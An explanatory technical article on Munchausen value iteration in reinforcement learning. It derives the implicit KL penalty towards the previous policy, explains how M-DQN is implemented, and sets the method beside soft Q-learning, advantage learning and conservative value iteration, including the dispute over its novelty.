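# Munchausen value iteration and KL-regularised reinforcement learning

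## Background: value iteration, soft policies and KL penalties

Munchausen value iteration is a reinforcement learning method that gives an agent extra reward for choosing actions that its current policy already favours. With a suitable update rule, this bonus keeps successive policies close together, as an explicit penalty on rapid policy changes would.

*Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) takes its name from Rudolf Erich Raspe's eighteenth-century tales of Baron Munchausen, who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The name fits because a policy under training is only the agent's current guess about how to act, and the bonus uses that guess as evidence. The bonus might just as easily lock the agent into its early mistakes, so explaining why it should help requires some theory, most of which predates the method.

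### Decision processes and value iteration

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

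A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The action value q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following a given policy afterwards. At least one policy does as well as any other in every state, and its action values, q∗, satisfy the Bellman equation:

q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max_a′ q∗(s′,a′) ]

The expectation E is over the possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state.

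The unknown q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration approximates it repeatedly. It starts from any guess q₀, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get q₁, substitutes q₁ to get q₂, and so on. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to q∗. At γ = 0.99, up to 37% of the original error can remain after 100 passes, but less than 0.005% remains after 1,000. Once the agent has q∗, it acts greedily, taking the action with the highest value in each state.

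### Bootstrapping and DQN

Exact value iteration needs the transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state and action. An agent that plays a video game from the screen has neither. Q-learning learns from experience instead. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, reaches state s′, and moves its estimate of q(s,a) slightly towards the target r + γ max_a′ q(s′,a′). This target uses the agent's current estimate of the value of s′ in place of the true value, which is called bootstrapping. Errors in the estimate for s′ can therefore spread to the estimate for s. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist start from the observation that the agent has a second estimate, its policy, which the usual target leaves out.

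In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network replaces the table of action values. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) takes the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one estimated value for each of the 4 to 18 legal actions. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's estimate and the bootstrapped target. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally plays a random one. Of the seven games tested, it beat every earlier learning method on six and an expert human player on three.

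Plain Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, and DQN reduces this risk in two ways. One is the replay buffer, which stores the most recent million transitions and supplies small random batches for training. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so they make poor training data. Random draws break up this correlation and let the network use each transition many times. Mnih and colleagues also worried that the agent's current policy would skew its training data. If the best action is currently "left", the agent mostly collects data from the left of the screen. Including older play in the buffer reduces this effect.

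A 2015 version of DQN added the other defence, the target network. This is a second copy of the network that supplies the values in the target and stays frozen while the first copy trains. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm replaces its weights with the first copy's current weights. Without this delay, a rise in the estimate for one state often raises the target too, which can then raise the estimate further.

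The target network also makes DQN much like value iteration. Between two overwrites of the target network, DQN fits the online network to a fixed right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so each overwrite completes roughly one pass of value iteration. The pass is never exact, and Vieillard and colleagues combine all its errors (from sampling noise, a network too small to represent the function, or a fit that stopped early) into one term, ε_k for the k-th pass. Much of the theoretical case for KL penalties concerns how these errors accumulate.

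### Softmax policies and soft Q-learning

The greedy policy in DQN puts probability 1 on one action and 0 on the rest. Its logarithm is 0 or minus infinity, which is useless as a reward, so the Munchausen bonus needs a policy that leaves every action some probability. The softmax policy does this:

π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how spread out the policy is. In a state with two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, the softmax policy picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 97% of the time at τ = 0.03. As τ falls to zero, the policy becomes greedy.

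The entropy H(π) of a policy π is the average under π of −ln π(a|s). It is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln|A| for |A| actions, when all are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π||μ) measures how far π is from another policy μ. It is the average under π of ln π(a|s) − ln μ(a|s). It is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies agree. It isn't symmetric, and it is infinite if π takes an action that μ never takes.

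Softmax looks like an arbitrary way to turn values into probabilities. It is in fact the exact answer to a question: which policy maximises expected action value plus τ times entropy? Write π_q for the softmax policy above. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

q(s,a) = τ ln π_q(a|s) + τ ln Σ_b exp(q(s,b)/τ)

Now put this expression for q into the quantity to maximise. The entropy term combines with τ ln π_q to make a KL divergence, and the result, for any policy π, is

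Σ_a π(a|s) q(s,a) + τH(π) = τ ln Σ_b exp(q(s,b)/τ) − τ KL(π||π_q)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is never positive. The best choice is therefore π = π_q, which makes that term zero and gives a maximum of τ ln Σ exp(q/τ), known as the log-sum-exp. In the example with values 1.0 and 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is 1.031, of which 0.973 is expected value and 0.058 is the entropy bonus. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the true maximum by at most τ ln|A| and approaches it as τ goes to zero.

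Soft Q-learning is what results when the log-sum-exp takes the place of the hard maximum in value iteration:

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ τ ln Σ_a′ exp(q_k(s′,a′)/τ) ]

In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) presented an algorithm under this name and proved that the exact iteration converges. Their simulated robots had continuous actions, so the sum became an integral and they had to train a separate network to draw actions from the policy. Neither problem arises when the actions are a handful of joystick moves, and the change to DQN is a single line in the target. Vieillard and colleagues call that agent Soft-DQN and write the log-sum-exp as the average of q − τ ln π under π, which is equal by the identity above.

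Soft Q-learning counts entropy as part of the return, so the agent not only acts randomly at the current step but also steers towards states where it can act randomly later without losing much reward. An agent that learns ordinary action values and picks its actions by softmax is random only at the current step. Haarnoja and colleagues treat this difference as crucial.

### Three things to stay close to

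An entropy bonus is already a KL penalty. If u is the uniform policy, which takes all |A| actions equally often, then KL(π||u) = ln|A| − H(π), so rewarding entropy and penalising distance from u differ by a constant. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, use this equivalence within a general account of such penalties. Any other policy μ can stand in for u and the derivation above still goes through. The policy that maximises expected q minus τ KL(π||μ) is

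π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the maximum is τ ln Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/τ). The anchor μ supplies the starting odds and the action values tilt them. Almost everything then depends on what μ is, and researchers use "KL regularisation" for choices that behave quite differently.

When the anchor is the uniform policy, the penalty discourages the agent from settling on a single action. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted this randomness for exploration, for robustness when something blocks the usual route, and for pretraining, because a policy that has learned many ways to do a task is a good start for learning a narrower one. Some applications need randomness because a deterministic policy can't do the task. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) train policies that build objects piece by piece, producing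 each object with probability proportional to its reward.

Regularising towards the uniform policy introduces a permanent bias. Because the uniform policy is fixed, the penalty for deviating from it persists throughout training, and the agent converges to the solution of a slightly different problem. Geist and colleagues show that the resulting policy loses at most τ ln|A|/(1−γ), measured by the original reward. For τ = 0.03, 18 actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 8.7, in a game where a reward of 1 at every step would give a discounted total of 100. The typical loss may be far smaller.

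A fixed reference model, π_ref, is a suitable anchor when there is already a policy worth keeping and rewards are meant to adjust it. The standard example is a fine-tuned language model at the start of reinforcement learning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the objective as expected reward minus β KL(π||π_ref). It also includes a counterpart of the identity above, in which a policy built from a mistaken reward estimate falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For problems with many steps, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the corresponding value function, in which an average under π_ref replaces the plain sum inside the logarithm.

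The anchor π_ref is also fixed, so it biases the result too, and the bias can be much larger than with the uniform policy. If π_ref takes an action a thousandth as often as its rival, the action's value must exceed the rival's by τ ln 1000, or about 6.9τ, for the two to be equally likely. An action that π_ref never takes keeps zero probability, however high its value. This bias may be desirable if π_ref is good.

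Notation varies between papers. β multiplies the penalty in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, but *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) weights its entropy and KL terms by 1/β, so increasing β strengthens the penalty in the first paper and weakens it in the second. Haarnoja and colleagues use α for the temperature, while elsewhere it denotes the Munchausen coefficient.

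The remaining anchor is π_k, the policy from the preceding update. Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, say that it stops the policy from changing too quickly. They trace the idea to Conservative Policy Iteration and list trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and Munchausen value iteration as later algorithms based on it. Because the anchor follows the policy, the penalty shrinks as learning settles, and Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) note in *Geometric Value Iteration* that it vanishes once the iteration converges. Geist and colleagues introduce it for that reason, since it lets them regularise each step while still aiming at the optimal policy of the original problem.

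In the two-action example, with the values still at 1.0 and 0.9 and τ at 0.1, suppose the anchor takes the better action only 10% of the time. One regularised step raises that to 23%. If the anchor is a fixed reference, repeating the step leaves it at 23%. If the anchor is the previous policy, the second step starts from 23% and reaches 45%, and the next three give 69%, 86% and 94%. The penalty has the same formula and weight in both cases, but it determines the final policy when the anchor is fixed, and only how quickly the agent converges on the better action when the anchor is the previous policy.

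A moving anchor has a further effect, less obvious and probably more important. Each policy is the one before it times exp(q_k/τ), so after many updates, starting from a uniform policy,

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp( (q_0(s,a) + q_1(s,a) + … + q_k(s,a)) / τ )

The policy depends on the sum of all past estimates. If one pass overrates an action by 0.3 and a later pass underrates it by 0.3, the two errors cancel, whereas a greedy agent would have acted on each in turn. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, based their analysis of KL regularisation on this averaging. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) also treats the averaging as a crucial property, though the cancellation requires mild assumptions about the errors.

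Mirror descent value iteration (MD-VI) adds an explicit KL penalty towards the previous policy and, optionally, an entropy bonus that pulls the policy towards uniform. If the KL penalty has a share α of the total weight τ and the entropy bonus has the rest, the same calculation as before gives π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^α exp(q_k/τ), so each update multiplies an old policy's influence by α. At α = 0.9, the two-action example settles at 99.995% on the better action, which is the softmax policy for a temperature of (1−α)τ, or 0.01. The algorithm still averages past estimates, but less strongly because recent ones count for more, and it keeps a small bias towards uniform.

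MD-VI is awkward to run with neural networks because each new policy depends on all the earlier ones, so an exact update would require keeping every network since the start of training. The Munchausen bonus produces the same sequence of policies using only the latest network.

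## The Munchausen update and the KL penalty hidden in it

Vieillard and colleagues motivate the bonus by supposing that the agent already knows an optimal deterministic policy π∗. The logarithm ln π∗(a|s) is 0 for the action that π∗ takes in state s and minus infinity for every other action. Adding it to the reward would leave the best behaviour unchanged and make learning far easier, because the agent could rule out a wrong action after trying it once, even if the bad consequences came much later.

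A real agent has no π∗, so it uses its current softmax policy π instead. The bonus, ατ ln π(a|s), is never positive. It is close to 0 for an action that the policy nearly always takes and more negative for rarer ones. With α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03, the values that Vieillard and colleagues used in all their main experiments, the bonus is −0.003 for an action with probability 0.9 and −0.124 for an action with probability 0.01.

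This is a weak argument for the method. The logarithm of π∗ is a good signal because π∗ is optimal, but the current policy is mostly wrong early in training. The stronger argument is algebraic and depends on how the bonus combines with a second log-policy term of the opposite sign.

That second term comes from maximum-entropy methods such as soft Q-learning, which subtract τ ln π from the reward at every step and so favour improbable actions, whereas the Munchausen term favours probable ones. An update that contains both does more than soft Q-learning with a smaller entropy bonus, because the two logarithms come from successive policies and combining them leaves a remainder.

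### The two steps of M-VI

Munchausen value iteration, M-VI(α,τ), repeats a greedy step and an evaluation step. The greedy step turns the current action values q_k into a policy:

π_{k+1} = the policy π that maximises Σ_a π(a|s) q_k(s,a) + τH(π)

The solution is the softmax policy. The evaluation step then computes new action values:

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + ατ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + γ E[ Σ_a′ π_{k+1}(a′|s′) ( q_k(s′,a′) − τ ln π_{k+1}(a′|s′) ) ] + ε_{k+1}

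As before, ε_{k+1} is the error of the pass. With α = 0 the Munchausen term disappears and the scheme is soft Q-learning. If τ also goes to 0, it becomes ordinary value iteration.

### One training step of M-DQN

M-DQN is DQN with a new regression target. Write q̄ for the values from the target network and π̄ for their softmax at temperature τ. For a stored transition in which the agent took action a_t in state s_t, received r_t and reached s_{t+1}, the target is

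r_t + ατ ln π̄(a_t|s_t) + γ Σ_a′ π̄(a′|s_{t+1}) ( q̄(s_{t+1},a′) − τ ln π̄(a′|s_{t+1}) )

The first term is the reward from the game. The second is the Munchausen term, which depends on the action the agent took. The sum over actions is the value of the next state, which is again the log-sum-exp of its action values. So without the second term, this would be the Soft-DQN target.

Every four environment steps, the agent draws 32 transitions from its replay buffer. DQN runs the target network only on the next state, but M-DQN must also run it on s_t to find π̄(a_t|s_t). The agent recomputes a transition's bonus with the latest target network each time it draws that transition, so an action that looked poor when the agent took it may later incur almost no penalty.

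Suppose that s_t has two actions, with target-network values 1.00 and 0.94, and that the agent took the second. At τ = 0.03 the softmax policy gives that action a probability of 0.119, so τ ln π̄ is −0.064 and the Munchausen term is −0.057. If the reward was 0 and the next state's actions are worth 1.00 and 0.97, their log-sum-exp is 1.009. Discounting this at γ = 0.99 gives a Soft-DQN target of 0.999, which would almost close the gap between the two actions in s_t. Adding the Munchausen term gives an M-DQN target of 0.942, which keeps the second action's value close to 0.94.

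The logarithm needs some numerical care. Dividing by a temperature of 0.03 multiplies every value by about 33, so a value of 3 becomes 100, and exp(100) is too large for single-precision arithmetic. Computing the policy first and then taking its logarithm fails in the other direction, because an action worth 4 less than the best has a probability of about exp(−133), which the computer rounds to zero. Vieillard and colleagues avoid both problems by subtracting the largest value, v(s) = max_a q(s,a), before they divide by the temperature:

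τ ln π(a|s) = q(s,a) − v(s) − τ ln Σ_b exp( (q(s,b) − v(s))/τ )

The largest exponent is now 0, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of actions, and the formula never computes the tiny probability itself.

The result can still be a large negative number, because nothing limits how far one action's value can fall below another's. The agent therefore clips τ ln π̄(a_t|s_t) to the range from l₀ = −1 to 0 before multiplying it by α, so the Munchausen term never falls below −0.9. At τ = 0.03, the clip affects only actions with a probability below about 3 in 10¹⁵. The entropy term for the next state needs no clip, because it weights each logarithm by the action's probability, and π ln π goes to 0 as π does.

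The agent then takes one gradient step on a Huber loss to bring the online network's estimate q(s_t,a_t) closer to the target. This loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of a single extreme target. After 8,000 environment steps, or 2,000 gradient steps, the agent copies the online network's weights into the target network, which completes one pass of M-VI.

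M-DQN computes a softmax policy but chooses moves as DQN does, taking the highest-valued action except for a share of random moves that falls to 1% early in training. Vieillard and colleagues chose this because a new network's values are all near zero, so their softmax is almost uniform even at τ = 0.03. In the driving game Enduro, near-uniform play earned no reward, so an agent that sampled from its softmax policy had nothing to learn from.

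The same change works for IQN, an agent that estimates the distribution of the discounted return instead of only its mean. Vieillard and colleagues build M-IQN by taking the softmax of the estimated means and adding the clipped log-policy term to the target for each sampled point of the distribution.

### Recovering the KL penalty

The proof that M-VI contains a KL penalty towards the previous policy needs only one definition and some rearranging. Define a second set of values by removing the most recent Munchausen term from q_k:

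q′_k(s,a) = q_k(s,a) − ατ ln π_k(a|s)

Start with the greedy step. It maximises the average under π of q_k − τ ln π, since the entropy is the average of −ln π. Replace q_k with q′_k + ατ ln π_k, and split τ ln π into a share α and a share 1 − α:

q_k − τ ln π = q′_k + ατ ln π_k − τ ln π

= q′_k − ατ (ln π − ln π_k) − (1−α)τ ln π

Averaged under π, the bracket is the KL divergence from π to π_k, and the last term is an entropy bonus. For every policy π, therefore,

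Σ_a π(a|s) q_k(s,a) + τH(π) = Σ_a π(a|s) q′_k(s,a) − ατ KL(π||π_k) + (1−α)τH(π)

The two sides are the same function of π, so the same policy maximises both.

The evaluation step works in the same way. Moving the Munchausen term to the left-hand side turns q_{k+1} into q′_{k+1}:

q_{k+1} − ατ ln π_{k+1} = r + γ E[ Σ_a′ π_{k+1} ( q_k − τ ln π_{k+1} ) ] + ε_{k+1}

The bracket on the right is the expression from the greedy step, with π_{k+1} in place of π. The same substitution gives

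q′_{k+1} = r + γ E[ Σ_a′ π_{k+1} q′_k − ατ KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) + (1−α)τH(π_{k+1}) ] + ε_{k+1}

This is mirror descent value iteration with a KL weight of ατ and an entropy weight of (1−α)τ. If the two algorithms start from the same policy and matching values, and have the same errors, they produce the same policies at every update. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the same decomposition for general α.

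The temperature τ is thus the total weight of the regularisation, and α divides it between the KL and entropy terms. In the Atari experiments, the weights are 0.027 on the KL divergence and 0.003 on entropy. The upper limit on α is 1 because a larger value would make the entropy weight negative and penalise the agent for having a more random policy.

After this change of variables, q′ serves as the ordinary value estimate, and q_k is that estimate plus a scaled term that reflects which actions the previous policy preferred. So even a perfectly trained M-DQN network does not output predictions of the game score.

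A variation on the proof applies to mean field games, which model a very large population of identical players through its overall distribution. In *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) set α to 1 and fully evaluate each policy before changing it. Both logarithms in the evaluation step then come from the same policy and cancel, leaving the policy's ordinary action value with no penalty. The KL divergence appears only in the greedy step. Without approximation, their algorithm produces the same policies as online mirror descent, an existing method for these games, so the extra log terms don't change the equilibrium it finds.

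Each of these proofs uses the rule that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, and each requires the entropy bonus to contain the same logarithm as the Munchausen term. Vieillard and colleagues make a broader claim, that the Munchausen term can be added to any method that learns from bootstrapped targets, provided the policy is stochastic. Zhu and colleagues tried it with sparsemax, a policy that gives some actions a probability of exactly zero and maximises a different measure of randomness, the Tsallis entropy. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the learning curve stayed almost flat over 50 trials. They attribute this to the mismatch between the ordinary logarithm in the Munchausen term and the Tsallis entropy, which has no logarithm to combine with it.

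The experiment doesn't isolate the lost KL penalty as the cause, because the logarithm of a zero probability is undefined in any case. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* considers adding a small constant inside the logarithm, but the logarithm still doesn't measure how far an action's value lies below the others, the way it does for softmax. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a generalised logarithm that suits the Tsallis entropy. The generalised logarithm of a ratio isn't a simple difference, but with a suitable definition of the divergence they recover an implicit penalty and the agent learns again. The bonus is therefore less general than its motivation suggests, and has to be changed to suit the kind of policy the agent uses.

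### How one network stores the earlier updates

An explicit KL penalty makes each new policy depend on all the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues note that agents that approximate this dependence with only one earlier policy tend to make large errors in the greedy step. Other algorithms, including TRPO, train a separate policy by gradient steps, which also solves the greedy step only approximately. In M-VI the greedy step is a softmax of the latest q_k, which can be computed exactly for a finite set of actions, whatever network produced q_k.

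The history hasn't gone away, because q_k contains it. For a softmax policy, τ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) equals q_k(s,a) − V_k(s), where V_k(s) is the log-sum-exp of the values in state s. Substituting this into the definition of q′_{k+1} gives

q_{k+1}(s,a) = q′_{k+1}(s,a) + α ( q_k(s,a) − V_k(s) )

Each new set of values is a fresh estimate plus α times the old values, measured from a baseline that is the same for every action. The old values contain α times the ones before them. Expanding the recursion all the way back gives

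q_k(s,a) = q′_k(s,a) + α q′_{k−1}(s,a) + α² q′_{k−2}(s,a) + … + a term that depends only on s

The last term has no effect on a softmax policy. A single network therefore holds a weighted sum of every estimate since training began. At α = 0.9, an estimate's weight halves every six to seven updates, or about every 53,000 environment steps in M-DQN.

The length of this memory depends on α, not τ. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) uses this in its analysis of mirror descent value iteration, letting both penalty weights go to zero while keeping their ratio fixed. The averaging remains in this limit. Its α is the KL weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so it matches the Munchausen coefficient. Vieillard and colleagues call the same fraction β in *Leverage the Average*.

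The drawback of storing the past this way is that the new network has to relearn the whole sum from the old network's targets at every update, and any error it makes enters ε_{k+1}. If the replay buffer no longer contains transitions from a region of the game, only the network's ability to generalise preserves the sum there.

The alternative is to keep the old networks. In *StaQ*, Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025) store the last M of them and compute the policy from their weighted sum, rescaled to make up for the missing older ones. Their β is the weight called α here, and their α is the inverse of the total temperature. They prove that if M is large enough, the truncation alone doesn't stop the algorithm from converging to the optimal policy of the entropy-regularised problem. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as M grew, then levelled off close to that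 of the full sum. At a weight of 0.9, the latest 44 estimates make up 99% of the total weight, so a finite memory loses little, but at 0.99 it would take 459 estimates to reach the same share.

Davey and colleagues evaluate the stored networks in parallel on a graphics processor and report that a larger M hardly affects running time on problems of this size. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, describes stored copies as extremely inefficient and uses the Munchausen method instead. Both judgements may be right, since the resources needed depend on how large the networks are and how many the algorithm must keep.

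### A one-state example

The smallest example that shows the effect of the memory has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. In this example, τ = 1 and q₀ = 0 for both actions.

Let g_k be the gap q_k(first) − q_k(second). Both actions lead to the same next state, so the discounted term in the evaluation step is the same for both and drops out of the gap, along with γ. The rewards contribute 1. For a softmax policy the difference between the two log-probabilities, multiplied by τ, is exactly g_k, so the Munchausen term contributes αg_k. The result is

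g_{k+1} = 1 + αg_k

and the softmax policy takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g_k)).

| Updates | α = 0: gap | α = 0: probability | α = 0.9: gap | α = 0.9: probability | α = 1: gap | α = 1: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.90 | 0.870 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 2.71 | 0.938 | 3 | 0.953 |
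| 4 | 1 | 0.731 | 3.44 | 0.969 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.731 | 10 | 0.99995 | no limit | 1 |

In soft Q-learning, the probability of the better action reaches 0.731 after one update and stays there, because each update discards the evidence from earlier ones. With α = 1 the evidence accumulates, and every update multiplies the odds on the better action by e, about 2.72. The explicit KL penalty gives the same odds, since it multiplies the previous policy by exp(q′_k/τ) and the two values of q′_k always differ by 1. With α = 0.9 the gap approaches 10, where each update adds as much evidence as is lost from earlier ones.

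The accumulated gap also protects the policy from a bad update. Suppose one update overrates the worse action by 3. In soft Q-learning, the gap falls from 1 to −2, and the better action's probability is 0.119 for that update. With α = 0.9 and the gap already near 10, the same error reduces the gap to 7, and the probability stays above 0.999.

The example also settles part of the worry that the bonus might lock the agent into its early guesses. Let both actions pay 0. The recursion becomes

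g_{k+1} = αg_k

and from equal starting values the gap stays at 0 for every α. The bonus alone never sharpens the policy. If a random initial guess favours the first action by 2, its probability starts at 0.881. With α = 0.9 this falls to 0.858 after one update and 0.560 after twenty. Soft Q-learning removes the preference in one update, while with α = 1 it lasts for ever. The bonus can thus preserve an unfounded preference but not strengthen it.

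Preserving a preference slows learning when the preference is wrong. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, if bad early estimates have left the gap at −5, soft Q-learning prefers the better action after one update, while M-VI needs four updates at α = 0.9 and six at α = 1. These counts assume that every update covers both actions exactly. A learning agent collects its own data and may rarely try the action it has wrongly rejected, so recovery could take much longer.

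The clip in M-DQN shortens such recoveries, but it makes the equivalence inexact. For example, if α = 0.9, τ = 0.03 and two actions have rewards that differ by 0.2, the gap between their q-values would grow to 2 without the clip. The clip limits the stored part of the gap to 0.9, so the total settles at 1.1. If the rewards then swapped, the clipped agent would change its preference after four updates and the unclipped one after seven.

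The clip matters more often than one would expect from the tiny probabilities involved. At α = 0.9, the gap in q grows to ten times the underlying difference, so any action worse than the best by more than about 0.1 eventually reaches the clip. This hardly affects the policy at the time, because the agent would almost never choose such an action anyway. But the equivalence theorem then holds for M-DQN only if the error term ε_{k+1} includes the clip's effect. The clip raises the rejected action's value at every update, so averaging over updates doesn't remove this error.

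## Soft Q-learning, advantage learning and the action gap

Substituting q_k(s,a) − V_k(s) for τ ln π_{k+1}(a|s), where V_k(s) is again the log-sum-exp of the values in state s, removes every logarithm of the policy from M-VI. The Munchausen term becomes α(q_k − V_k) and the next-state term becomes V_k(s′). The whole algorithm then fits on one line:

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V_k(s′) ] + α ( q_k(s,a) − V_k(s) ) + ε_{k+1}

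The reward and the discounted value make up the soft Q-learning update. M-VI adds α times a smooth advantage, which is the action's value minus a smoothed maximum over the state's actions. The smoothed maximum is never below the true maximum, so this advantage is never positive. In the earlier M-DQN example, with action values of 1.00 and 0.94, the added term lowers the worse action's target by 0.057 and the better action's by 0.003. The update therefore widens the gap between the two actions' values, as other algorithms had done for two decades before M-VI.

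### The relatives of M-VI

Setting α to 0 deletes the advantage and leaves soft Q-learning. If τ goes to 0 instead, V_k(s) becomes the largest action value, and the update without errors is

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max_a′ q_k(s′,a′) ] + α ( q_k(s,a) − max_b q_k(s,b) )

This is advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1999 for control problems in continuous time. The action that currently looks best has an advantage of zero, so it keeps its ordinary value iteration target, while every other action gets a target below its ordinary one. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) proved in *Increasing the Action Gap* that exact advantage learning still finds an optimal policy. The log-policy form of the update is undefined at τ = 0, so Vieillard and colleagues implemented advantage learning separately for their comparisons, using the difference between each action's value and the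 maximum.

Setting α to 1 and keeping τ positive gives a form of dynamic policy programming, which Azar, Gómez and Kappen introduced in 2012. They also proposed a variant that replaces the log-sum-exp with the average value under the softmax policy. The method has had little success with neural networks. Vieillard and colleagues describe a deep version as less efficient than DQN, although its developers had found it better in an experiment with few interactions. One likely reason for the limited success is that the values of inferior actions fall without limit when α = 1, so the network has to fit numbers of ever larger magnitude.

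Conservative value iteration, described by Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2019) in *Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators*, is the closest relative of M-VI and covers the whole range of α. It differs from M-VI only in taking the logarithm of the average of exp(q/τ) over the actions, where M-VI takes the logarithm of the sum. This lowers V_k by τ ln|A| in every state, which shifts every target by (α−γ)τ ln|A|. A shift common to all states and actions has no effect on a softmax policy, so the two algorithms produce identical policies if they have the same starting values and the same errors. Each update multiplies the existing shift by γ and adds the same constant again. With M-DQN's settings and 18 actions, the values in conservative value iteration end up about 0.78 lower than in M-VI.

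### The dispute over novelty

One of the four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Vieillard and colleagues' paper objected that the method and its variants were essentially known algorithms for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and questioned giving them a new name. The authors replied that the reviewer had "deeply misunderstood the contribution", a phrase the reviewer quoted and rejected. In a revised argument, the reviewer said that M-DQN and soft Q-learning use two versions of the same Bellman equation, and that reversing the sign of a regularisation term probably makes little difference to the theory.

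The change matters more than that argument suggests. In the one-state example, the gap between the two actions stops at 1 under soft Q-learning but grows to 10 under M-VI, because M-VI carries earlier estimates forward. The reviewer did concede that the update behaves as if it had a penalty for leaving the previous policy, even though neither of its log-policy terms refers to that policy, and thought this should have been the paper's main claim.

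The objection would have been stronger if the reviewer had cited conservative value iteration as the precedent. Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017) present an earlier version of that algorithm, called generalised value iteration, in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming*. They start from an explicit KL penalty towards the previous policy and an entropy bonus, then define a new value function by adding ατ times the logarithm of the policy, plus a constant, to the ordinary one. The log-policy term is the Munchausen term, with the same coefficient, published three years earlier. Kozuno (2020), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Theoretical Analysis*, proves that an agent can store either the ordinary values or the new ones and get the same policies, provided the errors are the same.

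So the implicit KL penalty was not new in 2020. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that their update is very close to conservative value iteration, which they say is, to their knowledge, purely theoretical. They added the interpretation of the log-policy term as a reward, which makes the term easy to insert into an existing agent, and built deep agents that worked on a large set of games. Another reviewer considered the algorithm reasonably novel but advised against claiming strong novelty, and a third asked for a more modest account of the theory. Both recommendations seem fair.

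### Where each algorithm converges

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that the soft Q-learning update has exactly one fixed point, a set of values that the update leaves unchanged. The fixed point is the optimum for reward plus τ times entropy. M-VI has a different one. To find it, drop the errors, suppose that the values have settled at q, and write q′ for the soft Q-learning part, r + γE[V(s′)]. The update becomes q = q′ + α(q − V), which rearranges to

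q(s,a) − V(s) = ( q′(s,a) − V(s) ) / (1−α)

Dividing by τ and taking exponentials turns the left-hand side into the softmax policy:

π(a|s) = exp( ( q′(s,a) − V(s) ) / ((1−α)τ) )

The probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) is the log-sum-exp of q′ at temperature (1−α)τ. Since q′ is the reward plus the discounted V, it solves the soft Q-learning equation at that lower temperature. M-VI therefore converges to the optimum for reward plus (1−α)τ times entropy, which agrees with the KL interpretation.

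The algebra identifies the fixed point but doesn't prove that M-VI converges to it. Soft Q-learning converges because each update brings any two sets of values closer together, but M-VI's advantage term can break this property. In 2017, Kozuno and colleagues gave a longer proof of convergence for every α below 1.

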